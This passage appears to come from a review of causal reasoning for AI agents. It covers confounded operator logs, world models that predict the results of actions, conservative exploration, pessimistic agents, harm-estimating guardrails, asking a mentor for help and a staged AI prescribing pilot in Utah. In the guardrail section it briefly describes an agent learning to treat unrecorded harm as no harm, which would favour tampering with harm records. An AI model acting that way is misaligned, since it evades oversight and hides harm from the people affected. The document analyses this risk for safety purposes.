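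An agent that replaces people can therefore lose information it could not get any other way. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and performance, and propose an algorithm for deciding when to ask for human input if the agent can ask only a limited number of times.

However, the agent can learn when an inclination is wrong only by sometimes overruling it. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) argues that overruling a doctor's or patient's decision is often unethical or impossible. It suggests using data on whether patients took the treatment they were assigned, which can also reveal something about hidden differences between them. The casino simulations leave other practical problems untested, because their inclinations are always recorded accurately and never change. Operators who knew that an agent might overrule them could start to answer differently.

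### What language agents should contribute

Most of these methods need a causal graph, or at least assumptions about one, and a language model can readily suggest both. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that the model should not decide the graph or the assumptions. They would let an agent inspect data, explain the assumptions behind each algorithm, run the algorithm the user selects and help interpret the result, but not add or orient arrows, set constraints on the graph or draw causal conclusions.

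Zheng and colleagues' reason is that nobody could then tell what the graph was based on. An arrow might reflect the data, a common belief in the model's training text, the wording of the prompt or a made-up mechanism. Small decisions can also obscure the graph's basis, such as dropping a variable without telling the user or lowering a threshold until the hidden cause the agent expected appears. They therefore want every suggestion to be visible, traceable and reversible, and to affect the analysis only if the user approves it.

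They built an online platform on these principles and illustrate it with nearly 20,000 responses to a 50-question personality test. Experts judged that the resulting graph agreed with existing psychological knowledge. But the example includes no interventions to check the graph's arrows and no comparison with an agent allowed to suggest arrows, so it doesn't show that the platform's restrictions lead to more accurate graphs.

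Records cannot distinguish Markov equivalent graphs, so choosing between them requires outside information. The case for using language models is that they were trained on a great deal of text about how things work. Some researchers ask models for the direction of individual arrows, while others give the models' answers to a statistical algorithm as starting assumptions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such methods could speed up analysis. Language models drew poor graphs in Deb and colleagues' benchmark, but this is weak evidence against the approach because the benchmark is set in an invented world, where general knowledge is of little use.

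The disagreement is narrow, because Zheng and colleagues allow background knowledge into the analysis once a user or expert has adopted it as an explicit assumption. They object only to an agent adding it on its own authority. That rule suits a scientist with weeks to study a dataset, but it is harder to follow for an agent that has to respond to an outage at night, when nobody is available to approve its assumptions.

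Where the knowledge comes from also matters. If an agent reads in a service's source code that requests wait for free memory, it has evidence about that service, whereas a general impression that full memory slows things down may not apply there. The agent could also test either one as a hypothesis, and the result would count as evidence wherever the hypothesis came from.

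## Trials of world models that predict the results of actions

The methods above estimate the effects of a few named actions. A robot with a camera meets too many different situations for those methods, and it has no list of variables from which to draw a causal graph. It can learn a world model instead. Capable agents may encode such a model whatever their design, as Richens and colleagues proved, but in these trials developers train one on purpose and let the agent try out actions in it.

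### Training a model and planning with it

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines the basic kind of model as a probability distribution over the next observation o, given the history h and the current action a:

p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Each training example contains a history, the action somebody took, and what happened next. To plan, the agent runs the model forward for several candidate actions, scores the predicted results and picks the best. In model predictive control, the agent takes only the first step of the best plan, observes the real result and plans again.

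A model trained on the operators' log would take the action as an input but still predict 70% recovery after a restart and 50% without one, so a planner that used it would always restart. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, gives conditions under which p(s | h, a) equals p(s | h, do(a)). The main one is that nothing outside the recorded history influenced both the action and its result. This condition can hold even when the model's inputs are incomplete. For example, if the operators had decided whether to restart by tossing a coin, a model without data on the load would correctly predict 55% recovery after a restart and 65% without one. If unrecorded information affected the choice of action, possible remedies are to explore at random, record what the demonstrators saw, or make explicit assumptions about the confounder.

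*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) points out that if a demonstrator never takes an action, the records fit both a world where the action always works and one where it never does.

### Agents that confound their own models

An agent's own experience can create this problem. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* studies models that predict the reward of a plan without predicting what the agent will see along the way. Skipping those predictions saves a lot of computation when observations are images.

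In its main example, an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. An experienced agent hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, so in its records "visit the forest, then hug" nearly always earned 1. The model therefore predicts a reward of almost 1 for a plan to hug whichever bear appears, but the true average is 0.25. If staying at home earns 0.6, the agent will wrongly choose the forest, where even the best policy earns an average of only 0.5.

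The remedy uses the action the agent intended, which random exploration sometimes replaced with another. The records then include hugs the agent gave when it had intended to run, and the model learns that these bring a reward of −0.5. Back-door adjustment gives always hugging an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. The agent's intention provides information about the bear, just as the gamblers' inclinations provided information about the slot machines.

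In a simulated maze with food on a randomly chosen side, the corrected model predicted food in about half of its runs, which is the correct rate, while the uncorrected model predicted it too often. Planning with the corrected model also earned more reward in a simplified version of Pac-Man. The correction accounts for changes in the agent's policy but not for changes in the environment.

### The interventional risk gap

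Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, released in October 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, work out how much error confounding causes. They consider language-model agents that coordinate several modules, such as a shop's payment and shipping services. An observational model learns how module j's next state depends on the current state X and on an action in module k:

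P(Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Aₖ,ₜ = a)

An agent that is about to act needs the same expression with do(Aₖ,ₜ = a), which can differ if there is a hidden confounder.

Song and Cai prove that the best possible observational model has an expected squared error under intervention of at least the average of (m − f)², where f is the model's prediction and m is the true average result when the agent acts. For a restart, f is 0.70 and m is 0.55, so the bound is 0.0225. The total error is 0.27, of which 0.2475 is chance variation that no predictor could remove. The remaining 0.0225 would persist even with a longer log. In a linear system, this part of the error grows with the square of the confounder's strength.

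The error then spreads to other modules. The effects of links multiply along each causal path, and the effects of separate paths add up. Suppose the prediction for payments is off by 1, a change in payments changes stock by twice as much, and a change in stock changes shipping by three times as much. The prediction for shipping is then off by 6, and its squared error is 36 times as large as that for payments. A second path from payments to shipping with an effect of −6 would cancel the error. Errors can also build up when modules affect one another in a loop. A loop that passes on 90% of an error each time eventually multiplies it by ten, and one that passes on 110% makes it grow without limit.

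In a synthetic system, raising the confounder's strength from 0 to 1 increased the observational model's mean squared error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed at about 0.040. The effect of depth was less clear. The gap between the two models was 3.39 at a depth of one, 3.31 at a depth of six and 4.24 at a depth of eight.

### CausalCompose: testing links and joining them

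Song and Cai's remedy, CausalCompose, learns each module separately and then works out how they connect:

1. Each module keeps a model of its own behaviour and records its actions and the events that other modules could notice.
2. After an action in one module, the method looks for a matching response in another, and checks across repeated runs that the direction and delay are consistent.
3. It joins the local models along the links it has found, to predict an action's effects further down the line.
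4. It can also check each action that the language model proposes. If a prerequisite is missing or the predicted effects conflict, the agent revises the action.

They also calculate how many trials this takes. Let q be the chance that a trial includes the relevant intervention and r the chance that the method detects the response. If E is the number of true links and δ the allowed chance of missing any of them, it is enough to run

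N ≥ ln(E/δ) / (q × r)

trials per link. For 10 true links, a 5% allowed chance, an intervention probability of 0.2 and a detection probability of 0.5, this gives ln(200)/0.1, or about 53 trials. If the agent intervened only half as often, it would need about 106.

The formula assumes that the method keeps a link after a single match, a rule that limits missed links but not false ones. Ten modules have 90 possible links. Suppose 10 are real and coincidence produces a match for each false link in 1% of trials. Each of the 80 false links then has a 41% chance of at least one match in 53 trials, so about 33 would survive. More trials would let more false links through. Requiring three matches would cut each false link's chance of surviving to under 2%, but the method would then miss each true link 9% of the time. The checks on direction and delay may remove many coincidences, but the theorem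 does not cover these checks.

CausalCompose also treats every action the agent takes as if it were an intervention, so its matches can reflect the same hidden factors that caused the observational model's errors.

### Where causal structure helped language agents

Song and Cai tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The sequence model predicts from past runs without causal structure. These are the success rates:

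| Agent | ALFWorld | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Sequence model | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Causal model without interventions | not given | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| True causal graph supplied | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

Causal structure alone often helped little. In ALFWorld, the agent solved only one more of the 134 tasks with the true graph than with no world model. In τ-bench's airline domain, the true graph did worse than the sequence model. The causal model without interventions scored lowest of all the methods in both τ-bench domains.

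How information was presented to the agent had a large effect. In a separate τ-bench test, highlighting the current goal without changing the graphs raised success from 45% to 75% for agents with the true graph and from 45% to 60% for agents with a discovered one. Gains on other benchmarks were modest. On API-Bank, which tests the use of software tools, a discovered graph raised the score from 3.6% to 4.6%, and the true graph raised it to 5.7%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the score rose from 14.8 to 17.7, and the agent made 42% fewer calls to the language model.

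The samples are probably small. Many τ-bench scores are whole multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 tasks per domain, so a difference of about five points could come from a single task. CausalCompose's exact ALFWorld score, 49.55%, is impossible in one pass over 134 tasks, so it must come from several runs or a different number of tasks. Song and Cai describe most of these results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

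The agent benchmarks also measure task success rather than confounding. The complete system checks prerequisites before each action, which could improve success even if no hidden factor had distorted the sequence model's predictions. The synthetic experiment is therefore better evidence for the risk gap than the agent benchmarks.

### Robot simulators that expect success

Large video models can serve as simulators for robots, but most recordings of robots show successful attempts. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 set-ups of such models would show a failure when the action should cause one. They kept the scene the same and changed the action, for example by making the robot loosen its grip or let go too early.

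The models' scores for preserving the failure ranged from 12.8 to 87.2 out of 100. Further training on mostly successful runs raised one model's task completion score from 14 to 92 but lowered its failure score from 48.7 to 23.1. A larger version of the original model had the lowest failure score, 12.8. The highest score is hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues warn that that model's videos were sometimes too poor to show a recognisable success.

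These tests assume that the altered actions would fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *World Models Dream of Success* by running such actions. In one set of simulated tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded, so the assumption can be badly wrong for milder changes. For the 484 that failed, a released model that had been trained further on its official data predicted success 80% of the time.

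Xu and colleagues prove that if the data contain only one action for each situation, a model that ignores the action can fit the data just as well as one that uses it. To fix this, they take a successful demonstration, change the action partway through, carry out the new sequence and train the model on what happens. This reduced false predictions of success to between 30% and 43% across four training runs. In tests with a real robot arm, the model depicted 10 out of 30 failures more like successes, down from 27.

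The model distinguished successful actions from failing ones better when it learned from deliberately altered actions than from failures in the robot's ordinary attempts. With equal numbers of failures, the average gap between the values predicted for successful and failing actions was 0.124 with altered actions and 0.014 with ordinary failures. This may be because altered actions show what a different choice does in the same situation, but the two sets of failures also differed in other ways.

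Better predictions did not lead to better control. The robots' success rate in the main simulated tasks hardly changed, and in another simulator, one version of the training cut success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. The repaired model also predicted failure for 38% of successful actions, up from 31%. A low rate of false optimism can be misleading, because a model that almost always predicts failure will have one too. On one set of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of successes.

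### Small differences that decide the outcome

A model that responds to actions also has to interpret the scene correctly. Luo, Yu and colleagues (*The Flip Test*, 2026) showed 11 video models pairs of nearly identical scenes with opposite outcomes, such as a box whose weight is just on or just off a table. The best model got both scenes right in 18.3% of pairs, while random guessing between the two outcomes would give 25%. Scores can fall below chance because a model that shows the same outcome twice gets no credit for the pair, and unclear videos count as wrong.

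When the prompt stated the correct outcome, the best score rose to 73.7%. The models could therefore often draw the correct outcome when told what it was, but could not work it out themselves. The image contained the information they needed, because a program that measured the image came close to finding the true tipping point. The experiment changed the scene but not the action, so it tests only part of what a planner needs.

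### Deciding when to trust a model

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, propose a certificate for world models used in planning. For each fixed alternative action, it takes the advantage that the model predicts for the planner's choice and subtracts a penalty:

predicted advantage − (model error × lack of support)

Lack of support is large when the planner's choice and the alternative are rare in the training data. The planner passes if the result is above a small negative tolerance for every alternative.

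In a simulated task of pushing blocks, decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others, on a scale where random choice scores 1. When a standard measure of video quality was used to select the same share of decisions, the selected ones had higher regret than the rest (0.49 compared with 0.26).

The certificate also helps to choose a remedy. When the relevant actions made up 0.5% of the data, collecting 300 new clips of missing actions lowered regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Training with more weight on rare actions did not help at that level, but it lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17 when the relevant actions made up 5% of the data. Generating more predictions per decision helped only when the data already covered the actions.

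However, the method assumes no hidden confounders. A model trained on the operators' log would predict held-out records accurately, and both actions would be common in the log. The penalty would therefore be close to zero, and a planner that always restarts would be certified.

### What another action would have done

After an accident, investigators may want to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This question belongs to the third layer of Pearl's hierarchy because it concerns one particular occasion, and an ordinary world model does not answer it. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recorded drive in which a red car comes out of a side street. A model given only the video from before that moment and a new action may predict a future without the red car. Using a simulator that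 could replay the same events under different actions, Zhang and colleagues found that two driving models failed in this way. Giving the models evidence from the rest of the recording helped substantially.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that training on what happened is not enough to predict what would have happened under a different action, however large the model. For many physical systems, it offers an approximate correction that adds the model's predicted change from switching actions to the observed result. Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres at full power and 5 at half power, but a current holds it to 7 at full power. At half power, it would have travelled about 7 + (5 − 10) = 2 metres. On four simulators, the correction raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The correction relies on the action and the disturbance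 acting as separate forces, so it may not suit software, where a small change can have a sudden effect.

### Planning when the kind of change is unknown

An accurate world model can become wrong when conditions change, and the agent may not know what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) represents each possible change as an intervention on part of a causal model. A POMDP is a standard model of planning when the agent cannot see the whole state. The agent keeps a probability for every combination of hidden state and possible change, and updates these probabilities after each action.

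Take the version of the web service where restarts help by ten points at low load and hurt by ten at high load. Suppose traffic has changed so that load is now high in 80% of failures or low in 80% of them, and let p be the probability of the busier case. The expected recovery rates are

Restart: 0.70 − 0.30p

Leave alone: 0.64 − 0.18p

The two are equal at p = 0.5. If the agent starts there, leaves the service alone and sees no recovery, p rises to 0.6 and the agent should leave the service alone next time. If the service recovers instead, p falls to about 0.42 and the agent should restart it next time.

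The best achievable value is the higher of the two lines at each p. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, over any finite number of steps, the value still consists of straight pieces that together curve upwards. Standard planning algorithms depend on that shape, so they still apply. But the agent must begin with a correct causal model and a list of possible changes that includes the real one. The calculation can also become very large, since 1,000 states and 50 possible changes make 50,000 combinations. The paper reports no experiments.

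*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses changes that may not have been listed in advance. Its world model has an explicit graph and a small set of numbers that describe how the current environment differs from earlier ones. When conditions change, the agent first adjusts only those numbers. If its predictions remain poor, it adds new variables to the graph. In CoinRun, a new background colour needs only an adjustment, whereas a new kind of enemy needs a new variable. The method adapted from few samples and outperformed existing methods in several games, but the proof that it can recover the description of a change covers only linear dynamics.

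### World models and causal graphs compared

A learned world model and an explicit causal graph can make the same mistake about a restart, but they store different knowledge and expose their errors in different ways:

| | Learned world model | Causal graph with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| What it represents | What the agent is likely to observe after an action | Which variables affect which, and how strongly |
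| Data it needs | Many examples of different actions in similar situations | Measurements of named variables, plus experiments or assumptions that settle the arrows |
| Main strength | Works with images and other raw inputs | Predicts interventions on any variable in the graph, including other people's |
| How an error shows | Results differ from predictions when the agent acts | Data contradict a particular independence or predicted effect |

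Errors are easier to locate in a causal graph than in a video model, because an engineer can test one arrow of the graph at a time, for instance by freeing memory to see whether response time changes. When a video model wrongly predicts that a grasp will succeed, the prediction doesn't show what caused the error. The model may have the object's position wrong, fail to take the action into account, or predict success because most of the demonstrations it was trained on succeeded.

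Either kind of model can fit the records well and still miss a common cause. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) points out that a world model can support causal reasoning only if it can observe or infer the relevant common causes. A graph that omits load has the same weakness, but a reader can at least see that load is absent. Always restarting would show that the 70% is wrong in either model, but not that the 50% is wrong.

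## Trials of cautious experimentation

An agent may have to experiment to correct a false belief, because some causes become visible only when somebody acts. But the action that reveals a cause may itself do harm.

In the restart example, the agent needs about 373 failures with a restart and 373 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point drop in the recovery rate at the 5% significance level. The restarts would result in about 37 fewer recoveries than leaving the service alone. Always restarting, the policy this experiment replaces, would result in about 75 fewer over the same 746 failures.

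The experiment looks much less attractive if a restart can do something worse than fail. If one restart in a thousand destroys data, 373 restarts have a 31% chance of destroying some.

### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose an action gains 1 if the agent's causal belief is right and loses 100 if it is wrong. A perfect test of the belief costs 0.5, and the agent can also do nothing. If the chance of error is 5%, the options are worth:

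| Option | If the belief is right | If the belief is wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | −100 | −4.05 |
| Test, then act only if the belief is right | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a chance of error p, acting is worth 1 − 101p and testing first is worth 0.5 − p. Testing beats acting when p exceeds 0.5%, and it beats abstaining when p is below 50%. Skipping the test is justified only if the agent is more than 99.5% sure of its belief.

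An imperfect test can be worth much less. If it catches only 90% of false beliefs, the agent still acts on a false one 0.5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 0.5. Testing first is then worth −0.05, so the agent should abstain. False alarms matter less here. A test that caught every false belief but also rejected 10% of true ones would be worth 0.355.

The test may also do irreversible damage. If testing a false belief causes a loss of 10, an otherwise perfect test is again worth −0.05. In the extreme case, the only test is the action itself, as when an agent runs a deletion command to find out what it deletes. The agent must then choose between acting, with an expected value of −4.05, and not acting, with a value of 0. Trying the action could still be worthwhile if the agent expected to use it at least six times and could stop after one bad result, since 6 × 0.95 − 5 = 0.7.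 But that assumes the agent can withstand the loss and continue.

All these figures depend on the agent's own estimate of its chance of error. An agent that wrongly estimates this chance at 0.1% will act at once, and an agent certain of a self-confirming belief will never give anything up to test it.

### Choosing the most informative test

An agent that decides to test still has to choose a test. The simple program that solved every blicket game picked the one with the highest expected information gain. For a perfect test of a belief with a chance of error p, the gain is

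−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The formula gives 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. In the decision above, however, the test is worth no more than abstaining at 50%, but 0.49 more than the best alternative at 1%. Information gain is a poor measure of a test's value when one kind of mistake is a hundred times as bad as another, because it does not reflect how bad each mistake would be.

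That did not matter in the blicket games, where no test could break anything. Language-model agents often chose weak tests even in safe environments like these.

*Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (Su, 2026) proposes an agent that strengthens, weakens or switches off one factor at a time and compares the results. If nothing changes, the agent considers whether its action was too weak or whether it was looking in the wrong place. Su reports that this identified factors more efficiently and reliably. On a live system, though, an agent that strengthens its action until it sees an effect may exceed the safe limit before it knows where that limit is.

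### Staying close to a safe baseline

Instead of pricing each test, an agent can limit its total losses. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) gives the limit as

total reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t, for every t

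where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and α is the shortfall that the company will accept. The method described in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) first works out which action the UCB algorithm would choose. If that action satisfies the limit, the agent takes it. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

Suppose the baseline is the operators' 60% recovery rate and α is 0.1, so total recoveries may not fall below 54% of failures. At first, the agent must allow for its own choice never working. After handling nine failures, the operators have 5.4 recoveries on average, which is 54% of ten, so the agent can handle the tenth failure. If α is 0.01, the agent has to wait until the operators have handled 99. As results rule out the worst case, the agent can experiment more often.

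Wu and colleagues prove limits on regret for agents that keep to the constraint and show that their algorithm is close to the best possible when each action's rewards follow a fixed distribution. They ran their tests in synthetic environments.

The constraint applies to the total reward, so it doesn't protect any individual. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* suggests health care and investment as uses. An investor can offset a loss with earlier gains, but a patient harmed by an experiment doesn't benefit from earlier patients' recoveries. Similarly, if the reward recorded only whether the service recovered, a lost database would count as just one failure.

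The baseline has to stay reliable too. If traffic grows until load is high in 80% of failures, the operators' own recovery rate falls to about 47%, and following the baseline would eventually break the 54% limit. Other algorithms, including some causal bandits that *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers, put a budget on costly interventions.

### Pessimism about every plausible theory

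A limit on average losses does little against a disaster that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent for this problem:

1. The agent gives a probability to every theory on a long list and updates these probabilities as it observes the world.
2. It keeps the most probable theories until their combined probability exceeds a chosen share β.
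3. It works out the lowest expected reward of each policy under any of these theories, and picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest.
4. It lets a mentor choose instead if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a worst case of zero.

Suppose an agent assigns 90% probability to the theory that restarts are harmless, 8% to the theory that they slow the service and 2% to the theory that they destroy data. With β at 0.95, it keeps only the first two theories and may restart the service. With β at 0.99, it keeps all three.

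The safety theorem concerns any event that has not happened before, within limits on how hard the event is to recognise. The probability that the agent ever becomes the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true theory. To define c, take a theory that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Its initial probability is c × w. While the event has never happened, both theories fit the evidence equally well, so no observation can count against the gloomier one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it on the list and avoids the event, even though nobody has told the agent that the event is bad.

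The guarantee requires extreme caution. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, setting β to 0.999 gives a limit of 100%, which is no protection. A limit of 1% requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while before the agent takes over, because this could greatly raise the probability of the true theory.

They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. But the proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and the calculations are practical only for very simple sets of theories. In earlier experiments, which they cite, Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

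The theorem also applies to good events. An agent that avoids causing anything unprecedented will avoid being the first to cure a disease. Pessimism also doesn't correct false beliefs. A pessimistic agent that thought the sun might not rise without a ritual would perform the ritual every night, so it would never learn that the sun rises anyway.

### A guardrail that estimates harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to single actions. Its guardrail blocks an action if any theory on a list of plausible theories predicts too high a probability of harm. A theory is on the list if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. (This α is unrelated to the shortfall above.) If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability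 at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm predicted by any listed theory never falls below the true probability.

The guardrail was tested on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high. Each episode lasted up to 25 plays, and the agent knew that one of 1,024 equally likely theories was true. For the guarantee to hold with 90% probability, α would have to be below 0.0001. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with α close to zero allowed few explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, they rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, they had no clear advantage over a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' estimates.

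Even when it used the true probabilities, a guardrail that accepted any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion allowed many explosions. If each play has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 plays is 93%. The risk limit for each action therefore has to depend on how many actions the agent will take.

Both approaches fail if the true theory is not among those the agent considers. Suppose that in every theory it considers, the 70% and 50% in the operators' log are the effects of restarting and not restarting. The agent will then choose to restart even if it acts on the most cautious theory.

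Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem with records of harm. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another when somebody records it. Both fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. If a harm goes unrecorded, the theory about records fits the data better, and the agent may come to treat unrecorded harm as no harm. Continuing to consider both theories would help only if the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful.

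### Asking for help

An agent without a reliable theory can ask someone who knows the environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why it may have to, using a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Without help, it can't guarantee a good result.

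Most theories of learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Others assume that it already knows which actions are safe, or that somebody regularly resets it to the start. None of these assumptions holds for a surgical robot operating on an unfamiliar patient.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor what to do in its current situation. They measure success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe on every step. This is a demanding standard, because an agent that is 99.9% safe on each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

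Their first result is negative. If nothing limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be, an agent must either keep asking constantly or accept that in the worst case it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The positive result needs a mentor whose policy is simple enough to learn, and an assumption called local generalisation. If μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then for any other situation x′,

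|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a fixed number. In other words, advice for one situation is almost as good in a similar one. The agent can then ask only in unfamiliar situations. Over time, its overall chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and it asks ever less often.

The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also pursue a reward. Learning may be extremely slow, because the limit on total regret grows with the number of steps T as

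T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, halving the average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps. With ten features, it takes about four million times as many.

Hidden confounders cause a different difficulty, because they can hide the information that determines the right action. In the version of the web service where restarts help at low load and hurt at high load, two failures can look identical to an agent that can't see the load, even though the operators would restart in only one of them. Local generalisation then fails, and because the distance between the two failures is zero, the agent can't tell that the situation is unfamiliar. It would get 55% on its own and would have to keep asking to match the operators' 58%.

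Both papers compare the agent with its mentor, who may not know the answer either. An agent that learned perfectly from a mentor who always restarts would therefore always restart too. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Vanessa Kosoy that an agent can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

What the agent asks for also matters. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. A person who would never think of replacing a Terraform state file and then running "terraform destroy" might still approve each step.

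### Reversible actions and copies

A mistaken belief does much less harm if the agent can undo the resulting action. Knowing which actions are reversible is causal knowledge, and an agent can draw wrong conclusions about reversibility from records. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that learns reversibility from the order of events. If one state always comes before another and never after it, the method infers that the first state can't be reached from the second. For example, a database always exists before somebody deletes it, and in most logs it never reappears.

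The method has a theoretical basis but no formal bound on regret. It could also treat a reversible change as permanent, because a log will contain no recoveries if nobody has ever tried to restore a backup. Treating a permanent change as reversible is more dangerous, and could happen, for instance, if the files deleted earlier in the log had copies elsewhere.

Experimenting on a copy avoids the damage altogether. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used saved states from 12 tasks that agents had failed. From each state, three versions of GPT-5.6 tried three responses eight times each: retrying, verifying the current result, and replacing the agent. Every attempt on a task started from the same saved state, so a failed attempt did not affect the next.

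Copies make large numbers of trials harmless, but the agent still has to run them. When the best action led by 40 percentage points, 128 runs per action were enough to identify it with high confidence in 97.9% of cases. When it led by six points, 512 runs were enough in under 0.1% of cases. By the same rule, an agent choosing between two actions with a ten-point gap would need nearly 900 runs of each for an even chance of identifying the better one at the 5% error level. This is more than the 373 for the restart trial because the rule relies on fewer assumptions about the data.

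A copy can also lack a cause that changes the action's effect. A test copy of the web service without real customers might always have low load. In the version where restarts help at low load, the agent would correctly find that restarts raise recovery by ten points on the copy, but would then do damage by restarting the real service when load was high. The copy must also be separate from the real system, unlike the test system in the PocketOS accident.

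### Whether language agents check or abstain

Experiments from 2026 give some reason to doubt that language agents check enough. Models that diagnosed cloud outages rarely declined to answer and often named a cause without enough evidence. But those studies tested only diagnosis, and a wrong answer did no damage.

Xu and colleagues' experiment is closer to the decision an agent faces after something has gone wrong, but stopping was not one of its three options. Its most useful result here suggests that an agent deciding whether to abstain needs to know how likely its best action is to succeed, as well as which action is best. With one run per action, two separate batches of runs by GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on the best action or actions 85.4% of the time, yet the chosen actions succeeded only 1.4% of the time in the second batch. The batches agreed because every action had failed in both, so all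 three tied for best.

Xu and colleagues prove that a record of which action won can't distinguish success rates of 90% and 80% from rates of 20% and 10%. An agent deciding whether to act at all needs to know which case it is in. If success gains 1 and failure loses 1, the best action is worth 0.8 in the first case and −0.6 in the second, where the agent should abstain. Success rates in the experiment were low partly because of its format. Of the 864 runs, 487 failed because the model did not follow the required protocol.

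A direct trial would let agents act, run a test or abstain, and would vary the loss from a mistake. With the figures in the earlier example, a well-calibrated agent should switch from acting to testing when its chance of error passes 0.5%, and from testing to abstaining at 50%. Researchers could then tell whether an agent acted rashly because it was overconfident or because it gave too little weight to the possible loss.

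### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

A medical pilot in Utah combines several of these precautions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions under physicians' oversight. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot runs until 5 October 2027 and has three stages:

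1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

The AI can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. It treats adults with creams and other topical products, and may not prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. The physicians mentor the AI, which needs them less often over time, and the restrictions limit the damage from any mistake.

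The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the arrangement is not an endorsement and prohibits Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for harm.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Such agreement can be useful evidence that the AI recognises acne, identifies reasons to avoid a drug and follows accepted practice. A physician who reviews a prescription before it goes out can also prevent a mistake.

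Physicians' approval of a decision can't show whether the treatment helped, because they judge the decision from what they know at the time and its effect on the patient appears weeks later. If the physicians and the AI share a false belief about a treatment, the physicians will approve the AI's decision even though it is wrong. An AI that copied the web service's operators perfectly would have had 100% approval from them for restarts that lowered recovery.

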